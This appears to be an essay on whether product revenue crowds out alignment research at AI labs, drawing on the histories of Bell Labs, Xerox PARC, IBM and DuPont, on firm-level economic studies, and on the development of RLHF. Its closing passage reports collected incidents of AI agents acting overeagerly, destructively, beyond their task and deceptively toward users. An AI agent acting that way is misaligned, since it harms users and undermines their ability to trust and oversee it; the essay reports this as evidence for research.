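Some labs have founders and researchers who set out to make AI safe, which gives those labs a high V in the square-root model. If V rises as fast as R, alignment keeps its share however profitable the products become. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus also allows for willing, unrewarded work, since it assumes that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay.

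The researcher in the 40-hour example was indifferent between the two tasks, so a small bonus was enough to move him to product work. Someone who would give up $200 to spend an hour on alignment instead of products would turn down a bonus of $100 an hour for product work but might accept $1,000. Large enough rewards can therefore draw away even researchers who prefer alignment, and at OpenAI and Anthropic those rewards can include shares in companies valued at trillions of dollars.

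Caring a great deal about how AGI turns out can also add to race pressure. Founders who think their rivals are careless may regard a rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call this attitude high enmity, and in their model it leads a team to take fewer precautions. Committed founders may therefore cut safety work to build AGI before a rival they consider careless does.

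Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given invited talks to lab employees, told Mills that there is a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" at the companies about whether they should stop. He is not a neutral observer, since he is a critic who thinks the labs should not put their computing power into improving models, but his impression is consistent with staff who value safety working at labs that keep racing. When people like him leave, the lab also loses some of the people most likely to resist.

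Committed people can do more if they control their own resources. In the example of the two chiefs, the research chief controlled 30 units and spent them on alignment without having to persuade the product chief.

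## What commercial pressure did at Bell Labs, Xerox PARC, IBM and DuPont

The third premise is that long-term research with no customer loses resources to other work in a company that sells products. AI labs have sold products for only a few years, so it is too early to know whether this will happen there. AT&T, Xerox, IBM and DuPont funded research laboratories from product sales for decades. For long periods they supported scientists who had no product in mind, which is hard to reconcile with the premise, but they later cut that research or steered it toward customers.

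### Bell Labs

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system when it founded Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. Scientists there invented the transistor and discovered the radiation left over from the Big Bang. According to the encyclopedia article *Bell Labs*, AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid the staff who developed the equipment it made, and AT&T paid for research and systems engineering out of customers' monthly bills.

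AT&T was a monopoly, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a return. Research at Bell Labs therefore cost shareholders little, and customers who resented paying for it had no other telephone company to switch to. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) adds that accounting conventions allowed AT&T to keep investing huge sums in research and development. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991), John Rowell, a former researcher, called the funding "a tax on telephone bills". He thought that having AT&T between the scientists and the source of the money also protected them from being managed for short-term results.

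Even so, most of Bell Labs did development work. Shortly before the government broke up AT&T, the lab had 25,000 employees (American Heritage, *Bell Labs*, 2025), but only about 1,200 scientists worked in the research area. Research took about 10% of the budget, or roughly $160 million of the $1.6 billion Bell Labs spent in 1981. Defenders of product funding expect a similar budget effect at AI labs. In *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, Noll (2015) credits the lab's success mostly to the people it hired, but calls stable funding another critical factor.

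The stability ended in 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust suit. It lost the customers whose bills had paid for much of the research, and it had to compete for the business it kept. The research budget still rose, which suggests that competition did not simply take money away from research. In 1991 the research area still had about 1,200 scientists and about 10% of the total, which had grown to $2.9 billion, an increase of about a fifth after inflation.

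The pressure affected what the scientists worked on. In July 1990 Arno Penzias, the head of research, told them that the era of university-style research was over and they would have to respond more directly to AT&T's business units. Managers planned to shift the research over about five years from 60% physical sciences and 40% software to the reverse, and expected the physics budget and staff to shrink by 15% to 20%. Some of this made sense regardless of competition, since telephone networks increasingly ran on software. General corporate funds still supported about 90% of the research, and the astrophysicist Tony Tyson continued to photograph distant galaxies.

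Business units are not always good at choosing research. Kumar Patel, who ran the materials division, complained that what they wanted reflected "yesterday's needs". His colleague Linn Mollenauer had spent about a decade studying solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel along an optical fiber. A business unit would have had little reason to order that work in 1980, when it seemed remote from any use. Later, researchers in Britain invented a new kind of amplifier that made it practical to send solitons across an ocean, and AT&T's developers became very interested.

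In 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into Lucent, a new equipment company. Lucent did well at first. At the end of the decade, MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* described a laboratory that had recovered from its cuts and still had scores of scientists doing basic research. Then the telecommunications industry crashed. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) gives most of the headcounts below. The categories changed over the years, so small differences mean little.

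| Date | Parent company | Research staff | Basic research in physical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | AT&T, as a monopoly | Not known | 300 to 400 |
| 1991 | AT&T, with competitors | 1,200 | Not known |
| Late 1990s | Lucent | 1,200 | 110 |
| 2001 | Lucent | 600 | 60 |
| 2008 | Alcatel-Lucent | 850 | 4, in fundamental physics |

Between AT&T's break-up and the late 1990s, the total number of researchers at Bell Labs hardly changed, but the physical sciences group shrank to about a third of its former size. Competition changed the direction of research well before it reduced the amount, so an outsider who tracked only the total would have missed the change until after 1999.

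In 2001 Lucent was still promising to spend 12% to 13% of its revenue on research and development, but revenue was collapsing, so the promise did little for the scientists. The company also sold or spun off whole businesses, and researchers went with them. A third of the physics group left in one spin-off, and about 50 people left when Lucent sold its fiber-optics business. Philip Platzman, a theorist who had been at Bell Labs for 41 years, said that if he had a good idea about fiber optics there was now "practically no one down the hall to talk to".

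The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory* reported that by the end of 2002, Bell Labs researchers had "relationship managers" who coordinated their projects with business units. Some scientists welcomed the focus. Lucent merged with Alcatel in 2006, and in August 2008 Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* relayed a report in *Nature* that only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department. Bell Labs' vice president of research told Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, that about 20% of its 850 staff, or about 170 people, were doing undirected research. These accounts could both be right, because by then most of the research was in fields such as networking, wireless and computer science. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years there, told Feder that for his first 30 years the instruction was to do good physics. Later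 it was to see whether you could help the company, and finally to work on something that would attract outside funding.

The break-up also created a second laboratory, Bellcore, which seven regional telephone companies owned jointly and staffed largely from Bell Labs. Its owners had local monopolies and at first little reason to compete with one another. They began competing in the 1990s, and *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*, in The Scientist, reported that this had made them less willing to use a shared laboratory and had contributed to their decision to sell it. Bellcore never had a crash like Lucent's, so it is better evidence than Bell Labs that competition can weaken support for research without a financial crisis.

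### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in 1970, on the other side of the country from the copier business that paid for it. Patents had given Xerox a near-monopoly on plain-paper copiers, and the profits were large enough to support researchers whose work had little to do with copying. By 1973, without any request from copier customers, they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display, and were developing Ethernet, which connects computers in an office.

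PARC is famous for inventions that Xerox failed to turn into successful products. Apple's engineers saw the Alto's interface in 1979, and Apple released the Macintosh in 1984. Xerox's own version, the Star, went on sale in 1981 at more than $16,000 a workstation and sold poorly. The laser printer was the main exception. A Xerox researcher developed it at PARC, Xerox began selling a model in 1977, and by most accounts the revenue repaid everything the company had spent on the center. Laser printers were similar enough to copiers that Xerox already knew how to make them and whom to sell them to.

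PARC's distance from the product divisions seems to have helped its researchers invent things but made it harder for Xerox to use their inventions. An alignment team that sits apart from the rest of an AI lab could similarly spend years on a good method for supervising stronger systems, then find that the people training those systems have built everything around a different one. Other companies eventually used PARC's ideas, and another lab might adopt a neglected alignment method, but that would do little good if the lab that ignored it built a dangerous system first.

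Xerox lost its protection from competition in the mid-1970s. A 1975 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to license its patents, and IBM, Kodak and then Japanese manufacturers took many of its customers. PARC continued for decades, though with less freedom. Robert Taylor, who led its computer science laboratory, left in 1983, and many of his researchers followed him to Digital Equipment Corporation. In 2002 Xerox turned PARC into a subsidiary that had to find outside clients, and in 2023 it donated PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute.

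### IBM Research

IBM paid for its research with profits from mainframes, the large computers that ran banks, airlines and government offices. It dominated that market for a generation. The government sued to break up IBM in 1969 but dropped the case in January 1982, the same day it settled with AT&T. IBM stayed intact, but its protection from competition eroded as customers moved to smaller, cheaper machines from other companies. The company lost almost $5 billion in 1992 and about $8 billion in 1993.

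Within a few years of its losses, IBM reduced its research staff, cut heavily in the physical sciences, and sent researchers to work with customers on their problems. In 2001 Physics Today cited IBM's retreat from fundamental physics as an example of a trend that also included Xerox and General Electric.

A good deal of research survived at IBM. Its physicists kept working on a magnetic effect that European scientists had discovered in 1988, and in 1997 the company used it in disk drives that could store much more data. This was basic physics, but IBM could clearly profit from it because it made disk drives. Research on quantum information also survived. Charles Bennett of IBM and several colleagues published their proposal for quantum teleportation in 1993, in the middle of the crisis, when nobody could have sold it. In 2016, IBM put a small quantum computer online for public use.

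Bennett's work was theory, and a theorist costs a company little beyond a salary. Some alignment research is also theoretical and might keep its funding in a bad year for the same reason. Experiments on large models, which need chips, would be more vulnerable to cuts.

### DuPont

DuPont made explosives for its first century and then used research to become a chemical company. Hounshell and Smith's *Science and Corporate Strategy*, a history based on company records and interviews with key employees, finds that executives at first considered research important but not central to their strategy. That began to change under Charles Stine, who became head of research in 1924. SCI's *Changing face of innovation in the US chemical industry* (2016) sums up his approach as hiring smart chemists, supporting them well and trusting them to invent something that would sell. DuPont (2013) dates its first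 formal program of basic research to 1927.

Stine persuaded Wallace Carothers to leave Harvard for the new program. In the early 1930s, Carothers's group produced the material that became neoprene, a synthetic rubber. It also produced the first of the long-chain molecules that led to nylon, which DuPont announced in 1938. Two years after nylon reached the shops, DuPont had more than 30% of the market for full-fashioned hosiery, according to American Heritage's *1930s E.i. Du Pont De Nemours & Company* (2024).

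Commercial pressure contributed to the invention of nylon, which people often cite as proof of the value of undirected research. In 1930 Elmer Bolton, who wanted practical results, took over from Stine. He urged Carothers to return to fibers after an earlier attempt had failed, and the group made nylon in 1935. Basic research supplied the chemistry, but without Bolton it might not have led to a product. A defender of product funding could reasonably cite nylon as a case where product goals improved research.

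After the Second World War, DuPont spent heavily on research in the hope of finding "new nylons". It brought out Orlon, Lycra and later Kevlar. Some were good businesses, but none did as much for the company as nylon had. DuPont lost about $100 million on Corfam, a synthetic leather for shoes, before giving up on it in 1971. Managers became less willing to let chemists work on whatever they liked and wait for inventions. In the mid-2010s, after a campaign by an activist investor and around the time of its merger with Dow, DuPont stopped running its central laboratory as a separate unit.

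DuPont had the nylon patents and about 23% of General Motors, whose dividends didn't depend on chemical sales, but it never had a monopoly like AT&T's. It licensed nylon to a competitor in 1951 and had to dispose of the General Motors shares in the early 1960s, after losing an antitrust case.

### Research into a firm's own hazards

DuPont also ran a laboratory that studied whether its products were dangerous, the closest parallel to an alignment team. The laboratory's origins lie in the dye industry. In 1895 Ludwig Rehn, a surgeon in Frankfurt, reported bladder cancer in three of 45 workers at a dye factory. DuPont started making dyes in New Jersey during the First World War, and in the early 1930s doctors near its factory began to find the same disease.

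Wilhelm Hueper, a German-trained pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had warned the company to expect this. *Workers Died of Dyes* (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, 2021) dates the warning to around 1930, but Hueper recalled in an interview that he wrote in 1932. By his account, he was first told that no DuPont workers had cancer, and about four months later two company officials came to tell him they had found 26 cases. George Gehrmann, the company's medical director, published a figure of 25 cases among 532 workers examined. Hueper had worked out that the cancer took about 15 years to appear, so the sick men were those DuPont had hired when the dye works opened. During those 15 years, the company could have checked its workers' health and found nothing wrong.

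On Gehrmann's recommendation, DuPont set up the Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology with nine employees. The board approved it in July 1934 and it opened on January 22, 1935, according to Hagley Library's *Haskell Laboratory for Toxicology and Industrial Medicine records*. At the dedication, Lammot du Pont, the company's president, predicted that the sales department would ask why the laboratory was producing data that might make customers think the products were unsafe. DuPont's *Haskell's Mission*, a brochure from about 1980, reprints his prediction.

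Hueper joined the laboratory in 1934. Other researchers had tried and failed to cause bladder cancer in rabbits and mice with similar chemicals. Hueper thought dogs would process the chemicals more like people do. He gave 16 dogs beta-naphthylamine, which DuPont used to make dyes, for two to three years and kept four others as controls. Thirteen of the 16 developed bladder tumors, the first time anyone had produced the disease in animals with a known chemical.

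He also asked to see the dye plant and was shocked to find dyestuffs scattered all over it. When he reported this to executives, they restricted his access. Nabavizadeh and colleagues write that DuPont obstructed his efforts to publish the dog experiments and dismissed him in late 1937. The order of events suggests retaliation but does not prove it. The full results still came out in 1938.

DuPont kept making and using beta-naphthylamine until 1955. It later said that 339 of about 2,000 workers exposed to the chemical between 1919 and 1955 (17%) had developed bladder cancer. The true figure was higher, because the company did not follow workers who had left. Michaels's *Doubt Is Their Product* quotes a 1947 letter in which a DuPont medical director warned another manufacturer of the danger, writing that about 100% of the original group had developed bladder tumors. The warning later protected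 DuPont from lawsuits by that manufacturer's workers.

DuPont seems to have wanted hazard research. Haskell had 226 employees by about 1980, and the company was spending more than $750,000 on some long-term animal tests of a single compound. DuPont dropped a flame retardant that worked well on synthetic fibers after it did badly in one of those tests. Many of the tests were compulsory, and the brochure attributes the larger staff and buildings to government requirements and a growing emphasis on long-term studies.

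DuPont's response to a finding could depend on who was at risk. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *High bladder cancer rate shrouds New York plant*, DuPont knew by 1955 that another chemical, ortho-toluidine, caused bladder cancer in laboratory animals. It protected its own workers but did not warn Goodyear and other buyers of the chemical until 1977.

Haskell is a case of crowding in by most of the measures applied to AI labs. Product revenue paid for the laboratory, its staff grew 25-fold, and its scientists published in good journals. Hueper's dismissal would barely affect those measures. DuPont had been willing to pay for his experiments, and the conflict arose over what he found and whom he told. A lab that gave its alignment researchers plenty of compute could still fail in this way if one of them showed that its best-selling model was unsafe. Haskell also had an easier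 task than alignment researchers do, because it was testing chemicals that already existed and its founders already had sick workers to explain.

### Protection from competition

Bell Labs, PARC and IBM Research did their most open-ended work while their parent companies had little competition, and narrowed it after competition grew. The narrowing came a few years later at IBM and about six years later at AT&T, where the research budget was larger than ever in 1991. DuPont fits this pattern less well because it had less protection from competition to begin with and lost it gradually.

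Part of the explanation is that a protected company has money to spare and keeps more of the value of its research. Suppose a study costs $10 million and will save the telephone industry $15 million. A monopoly gets the whole saving, so it pays for the study. A company with 40% of the market, whose competitors can copy the result, doesn't, because it would save only $6 million, less than the study costs. Noll (1991), in *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, argued along these lines that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay for most of the industry's research. He proposed a national institute funded by a tax on every service provider's revenue, which would in effect have restored the old tax on telephone bills.

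This applies fairly strongly to alignment, whose benefits would also go mostly to outsiders. No leading AI lab has anything like AT&T's monopoly to make up for that.

Haskell is the exception among the corporate laboratories. It grew during the decades when DuPont was losing its advantages, because the law came to require tests that competitors also had to carry out. A rule that binds every company can protect research into hazards about as well as a monopoly can protect basic physics, if someone can define the tests, as toxicologists could. Even this protection had limits. In 2001, during a long restructuring, DuPont reorganized Haskell as a business unit that sought more outside work.

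Of the other explanations for the decline of corporate research, antitrust policy is the hardest to separate from competition. The threat of a suit may have been one reason AT&T shared its research so freely. A 1956 settlement had made it license its patents cheaply or free, and Communications News' *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* (1983) observed that it could not fully exploit many of its own inventions. Mollenauer remembered that the point of good research had been good publicity. After the break-up, AT&T had less to gain from being seen as a national treasure, and Richard Howard, who ran a new silicon laboratory, told Physics Today that Bell Labs now "aggressively protects its intellectual property". *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* compared Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and found that the 1956 settlement led to a lasting increase in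 innovation, though only outside telecommunications. But antitrust policy can't explain the decline at IBM, which cut its research even though it won its case.

Another possibility is that companies no longer needed to do the work themselves. The federal government spent far more on university science after the war than before it, and by the 1980s a company could license a professor's invention or hire her students. If so, much of the research moved to universities rather than disappearing. Robert Dynes, who left Bell Labs after 23 years and became chancellor of a University of California campus, thought in 2001 that universities should take over this research but were not ready.

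The most uncomfortable explanation is that the research didn't pay. DuPont searched for another nylon for decades without finding one. Noll called Bell Labs "a costly development house" whose products did not seem competitive. If he was right, AT&T's managers were correcting a mistake that only a monopoly could have afforded, rather than being short-sighted. But the transistor was worth far more to the world than to AT&T, and a company that judges research by its own profits will cut work of that kind along with the failures.

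Four companies are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed. They are also an unusual sample, because people remember them for their great laboratories, so they had basic research to cut. Economists have tried to get around these problems with data on many firms.

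## What studies of many firms show about research under market pressure

A scientific article lists its authors' employers, so economists can count the articles that each company's staff publish. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) counts articles from 4,068 publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2006. All of the companies did research and development and held at least one patent, and their employees wrote or co-wrote 452,297 articles.

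The retreat at the famous laboratories was part of a wider retreat. Publishing fell in almost every industry, with biotechnology the most likely exception. Much of the fall came from new companies that published little or nothing, which lowered the average without any laboratory closing. But companies with established research programs also cut back markedly, and the number of high-quality articles fell most.

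The figures below come from *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study that ran to 2007.

| | 1980 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that published an article that year | 30% | About 10% |
| Firms that patented an invention that year | 20% | Just under 30% |
| Extra market value that went with 10% more publications | 0.74% | 0.20% |
| Extra market value that went with 10% more patents | 0.66% | 1.82% |

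Combined spending on research and development held steady relative to sales, so companies seem to have moved money from research to development. By 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*, research made up only a fifth of the $337 billion American businesses spent on both.

Companies published less in basic-science journals, while their publishing in applied journals hardly changed. This suggests that they were doing less science, not just keeping it secret, because secrecy should have led them to hold back the articles closest to a product. Buyers also lost interest in other companies' science. Early in the period, an acquired company with 10% more publications sold for about 1.7% more, but that premium later disappeared.

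The study also has some evidence on competition, which appeared to be a factor in the four case histories. Where Chinese imports took more of the market, companies published less and spent less on research and development, but patented more. Companies that narrowed their range of businesses also cut science. These are correlations, and other changes in the same industries could explain them.

Patents cited science as often as before, so companies still used science but left more of the research to universities and start-ups. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, offer one reason. They find that a company does more research when its own inventions draw on the results, and less when its rivals' inventions do. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), an earlier draft based on 800,000 publications, found that companies' patents cited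 both their own and their rivals' science more often over time, but citations to rivals' science grew faster. A patent citation is a rough sign of use, though, and misses anything a rival learned and kept secret.

### After a stock-market listing

Listing on the stock market brings in money for research, but it also gives managers a daily share price that they may feel they have to defend. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after they list would be misleading, because many list just after a breakthrough and their next inventions would probably be less impressive anyway.

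Companies that withdraw their plans to go public might be weaker to begin with, so Bernstein compared companies by how the NASDAQ index moved in the two months after they filed. A company is more likely to withdraw if the index falls, and a short swing in the index should have little effect on what its researchers invent over the next five years. Suppose a third of companies list whatever the market does, a third withdraw whatever it does, and a third list only if the index rises. If listing lowers a company's novelty score by 0.6, companies that filed before a rise will score 0.2 lower on average than those that filed before a fall, because the market changed the decision of only a third of them. Dividing 0.2 by a third gives the full effect of 0.6.

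Bernstein found that going public reduced the novelty of a company's patents by about 40%, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change. According to Andrews's (2013) summary for Stanford's business school, inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that went public, and the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48%. The public companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms, whose patents made up almost a third of their portfolios within five years.

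The method measures the effect only on companies whose decision to list or withdraw depended on the market. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), covered 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew, including 95 that withdrew in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. It estimated that novelty fell by about 50%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis.

The cause is also uncertain. Managers may have chosen safer projects that were easier to explain to shareholders, or inventors may have lost motivation once they could sell their shares. Companies may also have used the new money to sell what they had already invented, which could be sensible. Bernstein's draft has some evidence for the first explanation. Novelty fell less, and fewer inventors left, at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders.

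### Eighteen years for one trial

In 2011 *The New England Journal of Medicine* published trials of two prostate cancer treatments. A company funded a three-year trial in men whose cancer had spread. The trial in men with an early form of the disease took 18 years because the researchers had to wait to learn who survived, and the government's National Cancer Institute funded it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) investigated whether companies avoid longer trials.

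Researchers matched trials registered between 1973 and 2011 with survival rates for 201 groups of patients, defined by type and stage of cancer. For patients whose cancer had spread, the five-year survival rate was about 10% and there were nearly 12,000 trials. For patients whose cancer had not spread, the survival rate was about 70% and there were around 6,000 trials. Only about 500 trials were for cancer prevention. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

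Early cancers might simply offer fewer scientific opportunities. Blood cancers help test this, because regulators let companies show that a drug works by measuring blood cells and bone marrow, without waiting for deaths. The number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose. Blood cancers also don't seem to have been easier to study in general, since those with low survival had about as many trials as other cancers with low survival.

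Any sensible funder prefers quick results, so Budish and colleagues also compared companies with public funders. For each 10-point rise in survival, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and privately funded ones by about 13%. Over the 60-point gap between cancers that had spread and those that had not, these estimates imply a fall of about 41% for public funders and 54% for companies. If companies had responded to the delay as public funders did, they would have run about 30% more trials of the early cancers. This estimate comes much closer to measuring crowding out than the raw difference in trial numbers between the two stages, which would exist even if no company had to earn a profit. It is still rough, since about half the trials did not report who paid, and public funders may have chosen longer trials because companies avoided them.

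Impatience and patent law are two possible explanations for the difference. A company usually files its patent before the trial begins, so an 18-year trial uses up most of the 20 years of protection. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

### Buyouts

*Private Equity and Long-Run Investment* (Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg, 2010) found no sign that 472 private-equity buyouts led companies to neglect research. The effect might have been expected to be even stronger in buyouts, since private-equity funds borrow heavily to buy a company and plan to sell it within a few years. Patents that the companies applied for after the buyout received 2.49 citations in their first three years, 25% more than the 1.99 for earlier patents. The later patents were no less original, and their number did not clearly change.

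The funds may have picked companies that were about to improve, and Lerner and colleagues had no equivalent of the market swings Bernstein used to rule this out. They point out that most of the increase came two or three years after the purchase, too late for the buyers to have foreseen it. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the increase was smaller. Many of the companies were in older industries where patents mattered less, and most deals involved a division of a larger company or a company that was already private. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a listed technology company left the stock market.

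This is evidence against the idea that owners who want a profit always sacrifice research. But the companies also concentrated their patents in fewer fields, and the gains were largest in fields where they were already strong. That focus would help alignment only at a lab that regarded alignment as one of its main strengths.

Bernstein, in the draft, and Lerner and colleagues both counted citations for only about three years after a patent's approval. Patents with many early citations usually keep being cited, but an idea that nobody needs for ten years would look like a failure in both studies. Long-term alignment research may produce such ideas.

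### How well the findings fit alignment work

None of these studies measured safety research. A lab could solve a hard alignment problem without patenting or publishing anything, and a widely cited patent can make the world less safe. The studies are useful as evidence of how companies treat work whose benefits come late or go to other people.

These studies' findings about the direction of research seem more relevant to AGI labs than those about the amount. Listed companies produced as many patents as before, but less novel ones, and large companies gave up basic science while continuing to publish applied work. A similar change at an AGI lab would move alignment researchers from supervising future systems to fixing faults in current products. The fall in the amount of science is harder to apply to AGI labs because it happened while research and development budgets were roughly stable relative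 to sales. At a fast-growing AGI lab, the growing budget would also have a large effect on the amount of research.

Bernstein's comparison is also limited because both groups were commercial companies, and about half of those that withdrew had venture capital. The 40% fall is therefore the extra effect of listing on companies that already had to satisfy investors, and it could understate the effect of moving a lab from donations to sales. OpenAI and Anthropic took investors' money and sold products long before preparing to list, so much of the effect of commercial funding on them may already have happened.

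Capability research doesn't fit this pattern well, because AGI labs regard it as their main business even when the payoff is years away. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues studied the 1920s and 1930s, when some American companies began to pay for basic science. Companies were most likely to do so if they worked near the scientific frontier in fields where American universities were weak, especially if the companies were large and had few competitors. AGI labs also work at the frontier, in a field where universities can't afford the equipment. Applying the decline after 1980 directly to these labs would therefore underestimate how much long-term research they will do.

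That doesn't protect alignment. At AT&T, physics research competed for money mainly with work for the business units. At an AGI lab, alignment research competes with product work and also with capability research, which is just as ambitious and would earn the company far more if it succeeded. In this respect, alignment may face more pressure than research at the older companies did.

The finding about rivals applies better to some alignment work than to other kinds. Training a chatbot to follow instructions improves the lab's own product, so the lab has reason both to do it and to keep the details from competitors. A method for supervising systems that nobody has built improves no current product, which is a reason to expect labs to do less of this work. But a competitor that adopts such a method takes few customers away, and a lab whose leaders fear a rival's accident would want the rival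 to have it. An ordinary company gains nothing when a rival uses its science, so judging from ordinary companies would probably overstate how much the fear of helping rivals holds back this kind of alignment work.

Delay may also matter less for alignment than for cancer. A lab that expects to build dangerous systems within a few years would not have to wait 18 years for alignment research to be useful. AI labs can protect a model by keeping it secret, so patent law probably has little effect on what they do. Any part of the cancer result that comes from patents would not apply to them.

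The lesson about early measurements applies better to alignment. Regulators accepted blood counts because doctors could check that patients whose counts improved went on to live longer. Alignment researchers can test a method on today's models but cannot yet check whether the results will hold for much stronger ones, so measurable goals will favor work on today's faults. This problem is worse for alignment than for early-stage cancer, where a company willing to wait could have run the 18-year trial and learned whether the treatment worked.

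The evidence on staff departures also seems to apply to AI labs. Going public can make alignment researchers rich enough to leave, as it did the inventors in Bernstein's study. The listed companies made up for some of these losses by buying inventions from outside. A lab would find this harder with alignment, since few outsiders can study its unreleased models.

Founders who keep control after a listing, as Anthropic's plan to, might soften its effects. The evidence is that novelty fell less at firms where one person was both chief executive and chair, though this is a crude measure of control. Founder control also doesn't reduce the pressure from customers and rivals.

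Finally, AGI labs use the same models for products and research, whereas developing a drug for advanced lung cancer doesn't give a company's scientists what they need to study prevention. The studies of corporate science and cancer trials therefore probably overstate how much product work displaces alignment research on current models. They are a better guide to research on systems that don't exist yet, because that research can't share its costs with a product.

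## Whether customers pay for alignment

Some alignment work has customers, contrary to the fourth premise, which holds that alignment work has a long horizon and no customer. A complement is something that makes a product more valuable, as film does for a camera, so a company that sells the product has a reason to pay for the complement. Training on human feedback, which began as alignment research, is a complement to a language model because it produces a chatbot that people will pay for.

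### How feedback training became a product

GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's first API, had learned only to predict the next word of internet text. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had started working on a remedy in 2017. People would judge a model's behavior, and developers would train the model toward the behavior those people judged best. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that most researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive for the method to be practical. He wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could study where it failed and build better methods on it. The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games.

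OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model would score highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

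The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest version on feedback took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training a larger model. In a blog post from the time (*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*), a researcher recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities.

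The method also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax." The researchers worried that developers would avoid any technique with a high tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in.

Customers got alignment with their own wishes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, because the prompts came from customers, they were implicitly training the model toward what customers found valuable. A customer might want to maximize the time people spend on an app, which may not be good for those people. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, it wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did. In these cases the model did what its user intended, but other people could be worse off.

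### Whether it helped alignment

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its success prompted a dispute about whether feedback training had helped alignment or mainly sped up capabilities. Christiano defended the work, arguing that researchers could hardly make progress on hard alignment problems before they had put basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same components as feedback training. Christiano guessed that his own work on feedback training and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

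One critic, replying in the comments, thought the harm was much greater. The critic believed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, at least half of it due to feedback training. Christiano replied that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well, and that people would soon have discovered how capable language models were anyway.

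Christiano and the critic disagreed less once it was clear that the critic was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Even the higher guess is a modest delay.

The critic later cited Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney became notorious for hostile replies, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If they were right, the critic argued, feedback training was the difference between a chatbot that could make money and an "economically unviable" one.

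Christiano also thought that someone would have developed feedback training eventually. If so, alignment researchers did little harm by developing it first, but also less good than it seems. If nobody else would have developed it for years, they deserve more credit for the method and more blame for the race. This suggests leaving the methods that customers will pay for to product teams, while alignment researchers work on the problems those methods leave unsolved.

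### What researchers learn from products

Besides money, products give alignment researchers strong models to study and evidence of how people use those models. Customers' requests differed greatly from academic tests. The contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on public collections of tasks.

Customers also find failures that testers might not think to look for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. In 43% of them the agent was overeager, and in 17% it did something destructive. Almost 80% involved no damage or a recoverable loss, while 3.4% involved severe harm. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody verified them.

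METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a shorter list in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way. Such failures are hard for users to report, because users don't notice when an agent successfully deceives them.

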